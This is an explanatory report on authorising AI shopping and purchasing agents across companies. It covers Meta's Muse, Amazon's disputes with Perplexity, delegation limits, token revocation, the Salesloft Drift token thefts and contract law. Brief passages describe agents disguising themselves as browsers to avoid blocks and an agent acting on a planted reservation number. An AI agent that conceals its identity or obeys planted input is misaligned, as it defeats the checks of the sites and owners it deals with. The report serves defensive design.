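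Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), published at launch, says that each user's Muse runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud, and that passwords go into secure storage that lets Muse use them without seeing them. A separate agent called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions such as purchases. The two companies hardly disagree about the facts on identification. Search Engine Journal found that Meta's engineering account had told users that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity".

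Their statements about passwords can also both be true. Meta's system stores credentials, but Meta says the AI model can't read them. The public evidence doesn't settle whether that is safe. As of 22 September, Search Engine Journal had found no independent check of Meta's design, and Amazon had published no evidence for its concern.

Muse's request for its user's approval doesn't help Amazon much either. If a shopper agrees to a purchase in the Muse app, Amazon receives an ordinary checkout from that shopper's account, just as it would if Muse hadn't asked or the shopper had misunderstood the question. Amazon would have to rely on Meta's word that a person had agreed.

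#### Labels and signatures

According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, Amazon requires agents to include "Agent/" and their name in the user agent string, the text that identifies software to a website, with every request. Muse does not include this label.

A label is easy to fake. In its earlier dispute with Perplexity, Amazon alleged that the company's Comet agent had identified itself as Google Chrome, according to a passage of the complaint reproduced by Educated Guesswork. A rogue program could also call itself "Agent/Muse" and use any access that Amazon gave to Meta. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine compares using such a label to asking people to state their names at an unmonitored door.

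With a signature, Meta would publish a public key for Muse, and Muse would sign each request with the matching private key. Amazon could then check that the request came from a holder of the private key and that nobody had changed the signed parts. An impostor using Muse's name could not sign its own requests without that key. The IETF has a standard for signing web requests, called HTTP Message Signatures.

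However, signatures don't expose an agent that doesn't sign its requests. If Muse signed nothing and sent Chrome's usual description, it would still look much like a person using Chrome. Amazon identified Muse, but Search Engine Journal notes that Amazon hasn't explained how. The Infosecurity Magazine article says, without giving a source, that Amazon blocked Muse by fingerprinting its traffic patterns, a method the article calls expensive and brittle.

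Agents also have a reason not to identify themselves, because doing so makes them easier to block. Search Engine Journal found that Amazon's robots.txt, the file in which a website asks automated visitors to stay away, named 99 agents and refused them entirely. Muse wasn't among them because Meta had published no name for Amazon to list. Amazon's terms also bar any agent that Amazon has asked to leave, even if it identifies itself honestly. A website that wants agents to identify themselves probably has to offer them some access in return.

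#### Later developments

On 25 November, Herrera (2026) reported in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that the two companies had met several times to discuss connecting Muse to Amazon's store, but that it was unclear whether they would agree. Herrera's unnamed sources described search results and advertising as two major issues in the talks. Both companies declined to comment.

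Money may therefore matter more to Amazon than identification. Its advertising business brings in $68.6 billion a year, and an agent that goes straight to a product could bypass the advertisements. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in November that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". Even if better signatures let Amazon recognise Muse reliably, Amazon could still turn it away. By contrast, The Paypers reports that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, confirmed that Muse could complete purchases through its platform.

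### NIST's agent identity project

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on the wider problem through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). In February 2026 the centre published a concept paper proposing a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and it took public comments on what the project should cover until 2 April. Technology companies usually then join the project, build and test a working example with NIST's staff, and help produce a guide for others to follow.

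The paper is therefore an early step and imposes no duty on Amazon, Meta or anyone else. The article in Infosecurity Magazine, published after the Muse block, cites the paper as a sign that the industry understands the problem. According to the article, the industry still lacks adoption and a working reference to copy before a formal standard arrives. A guide from NIST could supply that reference, but companies that are connecting their agents now have to choose among the existing methods themselves.

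### Identifying the manufacturer's agent

The two companies can use identity chaining for the parts order. When the supplier opened the manufacturer's account, a supplier employee called the number listed in the company register and confirmed the manufacturer's trust anchor. The supplier has tracked each key change since.

The purchasing agent requests a grant from the manufacturer's login server that names the agent and the purchasing director it acts for. The supplier's server verifies the grant, finds the manufacturer's account and issues a token tied to the agent's key. The agent then signs the order, including the 400 parts and the $2,900 rush fee, and the supplier verifies the signature. The supplier now has good evidence of which company sent the order and that the sender holds the agent's key. It still relies on the manufacturer's signed statement for the names of the software and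 the director.

The manufacturer also has to delete the director's portal password from the agent's browser. Otherwise, the agent could use it to place the same order through the portal, and the supplier's log would show only that the director had bought 400 parts.

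## Checking what the agent has been authorised to do

The supplier still has to find out whether the manufacturer lets its purchasing agent buy 400 parts, and whether a limit that applied on Monday still applies on Thursday.

### Authority that can only shrink

Attenuation is the rule that each step of a delegation chain may narrow the authority it receives but never widen it. Let S₀ be the set of actions the principal may take, and S₁, S₂ and so on the sets passed to each agent in turn. The rule is then:

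S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Sₙ

The symbol ⊇ means "contains". The last agent may take an action only if it is in Sₙ.

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing director may spend up to $20,000 an order with any approved supplier. The director gives a planning agent the same limit with three suppliers, and the planning agent lets the ordering agent use one of them until 5 p.m. Each agent can place only orders that whoever authorised it could also place. If the planning agent had raised the ordering agent's limit to $25,000, it would have broken this rule even though it allowed fewer suppliers, because the ordering agent could then place a $22,000 order that the planning agent couldn't.

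The $21,300 order is outside every set in this chain, which is why it needs the finance lead's approval.

Reece requires that the relying party be able to check attenuation from the authority it receives, without help from the originating organisation. To make this possible, everyone in the chain can sign the limits they pass on. The ordering agent then presents all the signed limits, and the supplier verifies each signature and compares each set of limits with the one before to confirm that it is no broader. In many current systems, only the issuer's own policy enforces attenuation, so the supplier has to trust that the manufacturer complied.

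The comparison also depends on both companies reading the limits the same way. If the manufacturer counts the rush fee towards the $20,000 and the supplier counts only the parts, the supplier will see an $18,400 order and let it through.

Attenuation doesn't limit total spending either. The planning agent could give two ordering agents $20,000 each, and both chains would be valid although together they allow $40,000. Someone has to keep a running total. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Bounded Agents, a system that tracks a session's history and budget, but its guarantee depends on the system admitting actions one at a time. Two suppliers accepting orders at the same moment would break that condition unless they shared a counter.

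### Two conditions for every action

A valid chain shows what the agent may do on the principal's behalf. The principal must also be entitled to do it. If E(p) is the set of actions that principal p is entitled to take, an action a passes only if:

a ∈ Sₙ and a ∈ E(p)

Reece asks the relying party to check both whether the agent may take this kind of action and whether its principal is entitled to the specific resource. The second check would be redundant if attenuation held perfectly and nothing changed, because Sₙ would already lie inside E(p). In practice, companies often delegate a class of action, such as "change reservations", without listing the particular reservations, and entitlements change after delegation.

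Suppose the supplier's portal lets customers change their own reservations, and the manufacturer has allowed its agent to do so.

| Request from the agent | Has the manufacturer delegated this kind of action? | Is the director entitled to do it? | Supplier's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 300 parts for $13,800 | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Take 400 parts from another customer's reservation | Yes | No | Refuse |
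| Change the manufacturer's bank details | No | Yes | Refuse |

Without the check on entitlement, the agent could take the other customer's parts. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on something its principal has no right to. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that could write to a protected directory. A user told the compiler to send its output to a billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the file. An AI agent might make a similar mistake if a message it read contained the wrong reservation number, whether by accident or because someone planted it.

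Without the check on delegation, the agent inherits all of the director's permissions. It is then over-privileged, and anyone who takes control of it can change the bank details as well as order parts. A company might accept this risk because copying a person's permissions is easier than deciding which ones the agent needs.

The test requires information from both the supplier and the manufacturer. The supplier knows who holds each reservation, but only the manufacturer knows whether the director still works there and is still allowed to spend its money.

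### Ways of expressing authority

Most OAuth tokens use scopes, short labels such as "orders.write". A supplier that issues its own tokens knows exactly what its labels mean, but such a label can't specify a $20,000 limit. Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents are fixed once the server issues it, while agents can come up with actions nobody listed in advance. They think it is more practical to limit which resources an agent may touch, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets.

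Rich Authorization Requests, an IETF standard from 2023, lets software request authority in more detail, using named fields that could include a part number, a currency and a maximum price. The supplier can check an order against each field. The two companies still have to agree on what the fields mean, because the standard leaves that to whoever defines each type of request. An agent normally has to get another token from the server to pass on part of its authority.

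A relationship graph stores authority as links between people, agents and resources. The director might be linked to the purchasing account and to the planning agent, which is linked to the ordering agent. Software decides on a request by looking for a permitted path from the agent to the account. Ibrahim and Li use OpenFGA, an open-source system based on Google's Zanzibar, which can attach conditions to a link, such as a ten-second expiry. They add delegation to a company's existing access rules, so an action has to satisfy both, much as in the two-part test.

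Inside one company, changing a link in the graph can affect the next decision. But the supplier can't search the manufacturer's graph, so it would have to query the manufacturer's server for each order, or both companies would have to rely on a shared system. Reece objects that a shared decision system brings back the single administrator and the live connection that a cross-company design is meant to avoid.

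Capability tokens carry their own limits, and an agent can tighten them without returning to the issuer. Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, do this with a keyed hash, a checksum that only someone with the key can compute:

σᵢ = HMAC(σᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is a new restriction, such as "this supplier only", and σᵢ is the token's new checksum. The previous checksum, σᵢ₋₁, is the key. The planning agent adds a restriction, computes the new checksum and passes on the new checksum but not the previous one. The ordering agent can add further restrictions, but it can't remove the planning agent's restriction because it can't recover the previous checksum from the new one.

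The supplier would need the manufacturer's original secret key to verify a macaroon, and that key would also let it forge the manufacturer's tokens. Biscuit, a later open-source design, uses public-key signatures, so the supplier needs only the manufacturer's public key. This makes it a better fit for two companies that don't fully trust each other. Neither design helps if the token's original limits were too wide. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that software that chooses a token's scope for each task may rely on an AI model's judgment, and cryptography only stops later steps from widening that scope.

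A company can also require approval by n of m people, such as any two of three managers. If the managers sign separately, the supplier needs their three public keys and the two-of-three rule, and it learns which two signed. With a threshold signature, the managers hold shares of one private key, and any two shares can produce a signature that the supplier checks with one public key. The supplier can tell that two shares were used, but usually not whose they were.

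Requiring any two of three managers also makes absences less of a problem than requiring two named managers. If each manager is independently reachable 80% of the time, two named managers are both reachable 64% of the time, while at least two of three are reachable 89.6% of the time.

### Withdrawing authority

Revocation means withdrawing authority before it expires. The manufacturer might revoke its agent's token because the director has left, the agent has malfunctioned or someone has stolen the token. The supplier then has to find out about the revocation before it accepts another order.

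The supplier could check every request with the manufacturer's server. The answer would be current, but each call takes time, which adds up when an agent makes hundreds of requests. The supplier would also depend on that server being available. A server that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If a request needs live answers from three such servers that fail independently, at least one of them will be down for a total of about 130 minutes a month.

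Reece also identifies a privacy problem, because the originating organisation learns whenever someone uses its agent's authority, and where. If the supplier passed the order to an outside warehouse and the warehouse made its own check, the manufacturer would learn which warehouse the supplier used.

Alternatively, the supplier can keep a copy of a signed list of revoked tokens and check it locally. This is fast and private, and it works even when the manufacturer's server is down. But the copy may be out of date, so Reece requires bounded staleness, which means the relying party refuses to act on information older than a set maximum age.

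In an invented example, the manufacturer signs a new list every five minutes, and the supplier refuses orders when its copy is more than 15 minutes old.

| Time | Event | Age of supplier's copy | Supplier's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The supplier downloads a list signed at 10:00, and then its connection fails | 0 minutes | None needed |
| 10:04 | The manufacturer revokes the agent's token | 4 minutes | None, because it can't see the change |
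| 10:12 | The agent orders 100 parts | 12 minutes | Accepts the order by mistake |
| 10:16 | The agent orders another 100 parts | 16 minutes | Refuses because the list is too old |
| 10:20 | The connection returns, the supplier downloads a new list and the agent tries again | 0 minutes | Refuses because the token is on the list |

The supplier could have accepted a bad order until 10:15, 11 minutes after the revocation. If the manufacturer had revoked the token just after signing the 10:00 list, the gap would have been almost the full 15 minutes. The supplier also turned away every honest agent that relied on the same list from 10:15 to 10:20.

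The supplier has to measure the list's age from when the manufacturer signed it. If the supplier measured from the download, an attacker who controlled the connection could resend the 10:00 list at 10:30 and make it seem new. Measuring from the signing time still lets the attacker block updates and cause refusals, but not keep a revoked token working past the limit. The clocks also have to agree, because a supplier whose clock is three minutes behind the manufacturer's would accept lists up to 18 minutes old instead of 15.

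In 15 minutes, a faulty agent placing one $4,600 order a minute could spend $69,000 without placing a single large order. The supplier could cap the total it accepts between updates, or shorten the time limit and tolerate more refusals. Reece doesn't set a number but says freshness rules should depend on an action's consequences. The supplier might accept a day-old list for a price enquiry but insist on a live check before releasing reserved parts.

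Short-lived tokens reduce the need for a list of revoked tokens. If the agent's token expires after five minutes, the manufacturer can withdraw the agent's authority by not renewing it. The agent has to reach the manufacturer's server every few minutes to renew the token, so a long outage there would still stop its orders.

Revocation also has to follow the delegation chain. If the manufacturer withdraws the planning agent's authority, the ordering agent should lose whatever authority it received from that agent, so the supplier has to check that every delegation in the chain is still valid. Revocation is harder when an agent has two sources of authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent path to it remains valid. If the maintenance manager had also authorised the ordering agent, withdrawing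 the director's permission would leave the manager's in place. This is sensible when the director has changed jobs, but a manufacturer that has found a fault in the agent needs to withdraw both permissions.

### When a limit changes during a negotiation

An agent can rely on outdated authority even when nobody has attacked it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose agent is negotiating to buy server hardware in an online marketplace where the sellers also use agents. Maintenance problems stretch the talks over several days, during which the person in charge corrects the agent's mistaken $20,000 limit to $10,000 in the company's access system. The agent never checks that system again.

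If the price is $14,000, the agent had enough authority on the first day but too little on the last. Attenuation has to hold under the limits in force when the agent acts.

Even if the agent checked its limit again immediately before committing, someone might lower the limit between the check and the deal. A stricter system would check the limit and reserve the money in a single operation, so that the limit couldn't change in between. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent seek confirmation before the final deal. A clearance period would also help, but only if somebody looks at the deal before the period ends.

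The seller might not have caught the mistake even with a perfect revocation system. If the agent carried a signed token with a $20,000 limit, correcting the number in the buyer's access system wouldn't necessarily cancel that token, so the seller could check for revocations every second and find nothing. To prevent this, the buyer has to revoke the old token and issue a new one whenever it lowers a limit. A seller whose revocation list was no more than 15 minutes old would then refuse the $14,000 deal, unless the limit had been lowered in the last few minutes.

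The seller also has little reason to search for a limit that would cost it a sale.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, thieves used authority that hundreds of companies had granted to Drift, an AI chat agent that answers visitors on company websites. Drift belongs to the sales software company Salesloft. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, by granting it OAuth tokens. Once a company approved the connection, Drift could keep using it without asking again.

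Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's summary of an investigation by Mandiant, Google's security firm. According to the summary, intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took its customers' tokens. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account.

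Google's investigators found that the thieves used the stolen tokens from at least 8 to 18 August, exporting large amounts of data and searching it for passwords and access keys (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). They traced the problem to the tokens, not a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

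One victim, the internet services company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline of the theft. The thieves first entered its Salesforce system on 12 August and spent parts of the next few days studying it. On 17 August they copied the text of the company's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August and later found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

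Checking for revocation more often would not have stopped this export, because the token had not yet been revoked. That happened at least 12 days after the first known misuse. Short-lived tokens might have forced the thieves to steal new ones during their five days inside Cloudflare's system, but even a five-minute token would have lasted long enough for the export. Narrower permissions would probably have helped more. A chat agent that needs to look up individual customers may not need permission to export every support case, and Cloudflare now advises companies to give outside applications only the access they need.

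Kolhe (2026), in *When Your Agent Crosses Multiple Independent Systems, Who Vouches for It?*, blames the lack of a standard way for one organisation to tell others that it has revoked a credential. Kolhe leads AI agent products at Okta, which sells tools for this purpose. Cloudflare's three-day wait for news is weak evidence, because Salesloft and Salesforce had already cut off Drift's access on 20 August. Drift's email connection is better evidence, because Larsen and colleagues confirmed only on 28 August that the thieves had also stolen tokens for it. Google then revoked those tokens, and an earlier shared warning might have closed that access sooner.

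Permissions can also outlast the relationship that justified them. SpyCloud, a security company, lost data in the thefts although it was no longer a Salesloft customer. Trend Micro infers that nobody had properly deactivated SpyCloud's token when the contract ended. According to BeyondMachines, SpyCloud ended the token's access after the breach.

Okta was a Drift customer too, and the thieves tried to use its token. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* says the attempts failed because Okta's Salesforce system accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. This control would not have stopped thieves who sent their requests through Drift's own servers. CyberScoop notes that many companies don't restrict addresses because the work is manual and needs help from every vendor. Proof of possession might also have made the copied tokens useless, unless the thieves had taken the matching keys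 from the same cloud systems. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that from late October 2025, attackers stole and reused tokens from Gainsight, another application that companies had connected to Salesforce.

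## When an approval is legally effective

If the supplier ships the parts and the manufacturer then refuses to pay, a valid signature alone wouldn't settle the dispute. A court would want to know whether the finance lead had the power to approve the order, whether the order bound the manufacturer, and whether the manufacturer also needed the supplier's permission for what its agent did.

A company can owe money on an order even if nobody with the power to approve it saw it. An order that the company's staff properly approved can also break the other company's rules. US law has well-developed rules on who has the power to approve an order and when the order is binding, but its rules on permission from the other company are much newer.

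### The approver's power to approve

In agency law, a legal agent is a person or company that acts for a principal and can change the principal's legal position, for instance by signing a contract. The finance lead is a legal agent of the manufacturer, but the purchasing agent is not, despite its name.

The finance lead has actual authority if they reasonably believe, based on the manufacturer's words or conduct, that it wants them to approve such orders. This is the test in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow. A written policy is the clearest source of actual authority, but past practice can also create it. If the production director has approved rush orders for two years, and senior managers knew and paid every invoice, the director may have authority that isn't in the policy.

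The supplier can't see the manufacturer's policy or its habits, so the law also recognises apparent authority. A person has it when an outsider reasonably believes that the person may act for the principal because of something the principal itself said or did. Suppose the manufacturer told the supplier in January that the production director handled rush orders, then gave that job to the finance lead in June without telling anyone outside. If the director approves a rush order in July, the approval probably still binds the manufacturer, even though the director no longer has actual authority. A stranger who emails the supplier claiming to be the finance lead has neither kind of authority, because nothing the manufacturer said or did supports the claim.

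A company can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the manufacturer learns that the director had no power to approve the order and keeps the parts anyway, it has probably ratified the purchase. It must know the important facts when it does so, and it can't ratify the delivery while rejecting the rush fee.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, and the agent owes the principal duties of loyalty and care. Software can't consent, owe a duty or pay damages. The Restatement's commentary treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

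Companies have tried to argue otherwise. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 Canadian case of Moffatt v Air Canada, in which the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It also cites Mobley v Workday, in which a US court allowed a claim to proceed on the basis that the supplier of an AI screening tool, rather than the tool itself, had acted as an employer's agent.

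When a human clerk exceeds their authority and the employer isn't bound, the supplier can often claim against the clerk for wrongly implying that they had it. The supplier has no such claim against a program, so if the order doesn't bind the manufacturer, the supplier may have to bear the loss.

### Contracts made by software

Electronic-contract rules attribute a program's acts to whoever uses it. In the US, the main source of these rules is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. It covers parties that have agreed to deal electronically, and courts can infer that agreement from the parties' conduct.

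Section 14 of UETA allows two companies' programs to form a contract even if nobody was aware of what the programs did or reviewed the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form one. The supplier's computer could therefore accept the purchasing agent's order at 3 a.m. and create an enforceable sale before anyone at either company knew about it. The section removes the objection that no human took part in the contract and leaves other law to determine the contract's terms.

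UETA's official commentary assumes a program that stays within preset instructions, but it also anticipates software that learns and acts autonomously, and suggests that courts could interpret the definition of "electronic agent" to cover it. Section 14 should therefore not need amending to cover an AI purchasing agent.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry out such actions. A surprising result alone does not defeat attribution.

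If the purchasing agent clicks "approve" in the finance lead's account, the click comes from the manufacturer's own software, so the supplier has a good argument that the order binds the manufacturer even though no person approved it.

### Errors and unexpected orders

The error protections in section 10 of UETA mostly cover mistakes by humans and messages that change in transit. A person who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a seller's automated website can cancel if the site gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also tell the seller promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it.

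If two companies have agreed on a procedure for catching changes or errors in transmission, section 10 also protects the company that follows it. Suppose the manufacturer and supplier agree to repeat every quantity back before shipping. If an order for 400 parts arrives as 4,000 and the supplier doesn't repeat the quantity back, the manufacturer can avoid the larger order if the procedure would have revealed the change.

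Neither rule covers an agent that misreads a stock report and deliberately orders 4,000. Under Section 10, the ordinary law of mistake governs that case. US courts generally let a company out of a contract over its own serious mistake if it didn't bear the risk of that mistake and the other side caused it or had reason to know of it. They may also do so if enforcement would be unconscionable.

Under Article 8 of the Model Law, the other party can't rely on an automated action if the company using the system could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew or should have known that. If the manufacturer's agent normally buys a few hundred parts and suddenly orders 40,000, for $1.84 million, the supplier ought to suspect a fault. But if the agent orders 500 when 400 would have been enough, the supplier has no reason to notice, and the manufacturer will probably have to pay the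 full $23,000, including for the 100 parts it doesn't need.

It is harder to establish what the supplier knew if its own software accepted the order. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a dispute over trading programs that exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The programs always gave the same output for the same input, so most of the judges looked at what the programmer had known and found that the programmer had not known of a mistake. That approach is poorly suited to an AI agent, because the supplier's staff may never have written a rule about orders for 40,000 parts, and the model that accepted one might reject an identical order next time.

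### What a counterparty may rely on

The supplier is safest relying on evidence from the manufacturer itself: a purchase agreement naming who may approve what, a history of paying for similar orders, or a token signed by its server. The agent's own assurance that "finance has approved this" is weaker. The same assurance from a human clerk wouldn't create apparent authority on its own. The answer is less clear for software, because the manufacturer built or chose the program, and a court might treat the program's assurance as the manufacturer's own statement. But a supplier shipping $18,400 worth of parts shouldn't count on that.

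Reliance must also be reasonable in the circumstances. A sudden change of bank account or delivery address, or an order far larger than usual, gives the supplier a reason to check. So does a spending limit in the token. A supplier whose computer received "maximum $20,000" will struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the agent could spend $21,300, even if no employee read the limit.

Secret limits therefore mostly protect the manufacturer against its own agent. The manufacturer has good reason to send its limits to the supplier, because doing so can protect it against the supplier too. The supplier has an incentive to avoid learning them, since the less it knows, the more easily it can claim that it relied on the order in good faith. Their contract could remove this incentive by requiring the supplier to read the limits it receives.

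### When the other organisation objects

The manufacturer can authorise its agent to buy parts, but not to use the supplier's computers on terms the supplier rejects. The leading US case on this is Amazon v. Perplexity. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent that can shop on Amazon through a user's account. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents off the site, and sued in November 2025 when Perplexity didn't.

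Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and on a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

Its best precedent was Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that under this decision a platform could revoke an outside company's access even when users had willingly shared their passwords. The judges compared this to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and then enters the bank with a shotgun. The bank could throw that person out despite the friend's permission.

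On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the judge found that Perplexity probably lacked Amazon's authorisation whether or not the users had given theirs. The order was due to take effect on 17 March, but Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that day that the Ninth Circuit had put it on hold during the appeal.

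#### The August decision

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The judges concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so they didn't decide whether it had authorisation.

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the technical facts behind this conclusion. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers. Those servers send back instructions, which the user's browser carries out on the page. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

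Amazon argued that Perplexity was still directing the Assistant. But the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read to mean a person, and the person using the Assistant was the customer. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person," they wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

The definition of "whoever" isn't enough to support that step. The word also covers companies, and a company can gain access through a tool, so the fact that the Assistant is a tool doesn't by itself show whose tool it was. The route of the messages gave the step more support. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) describes how the court contrasted the case with Power Ventures, where the company had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site and the earlier judges had assumed access without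 much analysis.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law against liability. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for civil suits, and the judges worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary shoppers who used the Assistant into criminals. The California claim failed for much the same reason, although California defines access more broadly. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) adds that the judges found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak, including its claim that the Assistant made shopping worse.

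#### What the court left open

The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists questions they didn't decide, including whether Perplexity acted without authorisation, whether Amazon had suffered the required loss, and whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as the one gaining access. The ruling concerned a temporary order on an early record, so it didn't finally decide the claims it covered.

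The outcome could differ for an agent that runs in the cloud, as Meta's Muse does, because the panel relied heavily on the fact that messages passed through the user's own machine. The manufacturer in the parts order is in a different position because it is the user. If its agent enters the supplier's portal, the manufacturer has probably accessed the supplier's computers, and any dispute will be about authorisation, which the panel did not rule on.

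Platforms can also still rely on contract law. The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray points to hiQ v. LinkedIn, in which a data-collection company won a CFAA ruling in the Ninth Circuit but later lost on breach of contract, with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against it.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal on 18 August, according to FindLaw (2026). The court rejected Amazon's latest attempt on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then amended its lawsuit and alleged that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If Amazon can prove that,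 it may undermine the technical account the ruling relied on.

At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the judge had cut some of the amended case but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The ruling on the motion to dismiss means only that Amazon may try to prove those claims.

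### Should a platform be able to refuse agents?

Amazon pays for its servers and deals with the consequences when something goes wrong with an account. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon told Perplexity to identify its agents openly. A platform that can't recognise agents can't set separate rules for them, such as slower access or an extra confirmation before payment. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman accepts that server operators need a power to exclude so they can fend off hostile attacks. They can't always wait until an attacker has done provable damage.

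But Goldman also expects operators to claim more than they need. The customer already has the right to log in, compare products and buy them, and the Assistant does those things faster. Perplexity compared it to a browser that fills in an address automatically. Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. The digital-rights group EFF supported Perplexity because users operate the tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University warned that Amazon's reading could also apply to journalists and researchers who use tools that rely on volunteers' accounts to study platforms.

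The better argument for users is that a shop may have good reasons to exclude an agent, but this should not make every customer who ignores its wishes a potential criminal. Contract claims carry less severe penalties and require the platform to state its rules in advance. They still put users at risk because few people read a website's terms before sending an agent there, and Goldman worries that people would have to research their permission to visit every service. This is much less of a problem between a manufacturer and its regular supplier, because they can negotiate a clause on agents when they open the account.

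### Machine-readable proof of legal authority

Blycha and colleagues think existing law is too slow and too detached from the software to keep up. They argue that a token can show that a system granted permission, but not whether someone validly granted the legal authority behind it or who is liable for the result. They call this the "legal attribution gap" and propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) to close it.

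Under AULA, a company would enter its agent in an independent registry as a legal object tied to an identified person or organisation. A smart legal instrument, a legal document that software can also evaluate, would govern what the agent may do. When the agent acts, the system would check the instrument, along with any relevant legislation or court decisions then in force.

For the parts order, the manufacturer's instrument could state the $20,000 limit and name the finance lead as the approver for larger purchases. Before accepting the order, the supplier's computer could look up the limit, the approver and the company responsible for the agent. If this worked, the supplier would have less doubt about whether the order was authorised, and there would be a record that a court could use. Blycha and colleagues also argue that liability would be easier to insure.

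UETA and UNCITRAL's Model Law already set basic rules for who is responsible for an agent's order, so the gap may be more in finding and proving the facts than in the law. Two companies that know each other could get much of the proof AULA offers from a purchase agreement and a signed token, without a registry. AULA offers more to companies that don't know each other, but only if both have joined it and their courts accept its records.

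Software also can't reliably settle questions such as whether the supplier's belief was reasonable. If the manufacturer had told the supplier to ignore the $20,000 limit, a court could still find apparent authority, even if the limit was perfectly recorded. Someone must also turn legislation and contracts into clauses that software can apply, and a mistake in a clause could affect every agent that uses it. Blycha and colleagues list drafting, continuing common-law liability and people outside the framework among AULA's limits. They leave its threat model, legislative basis and empirical validation as open questions, so its benefits are still unproven.

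### The $1,300 over the limit

If the manufacturer's policy lets the finance lead approve orders up to $50,000 and the supplier has accepted the purchasing agent's order, the likely results under US law depend on what the supplier knew.

| What happened | Did someone with power approve? | Does the order bind the manufacturer? |
|---|---|---|
| The finance lead approved $21,300 | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody approved, and the supplier had no sign of the limit | No | Probably yes |
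| Nobody approved, and the token showed a $20,000 limit including fees | No | Probably not |
| Nobody approved, and the companies had agreed that orders over $20,000 need the finance lead's signature | No | Almost certainly not |

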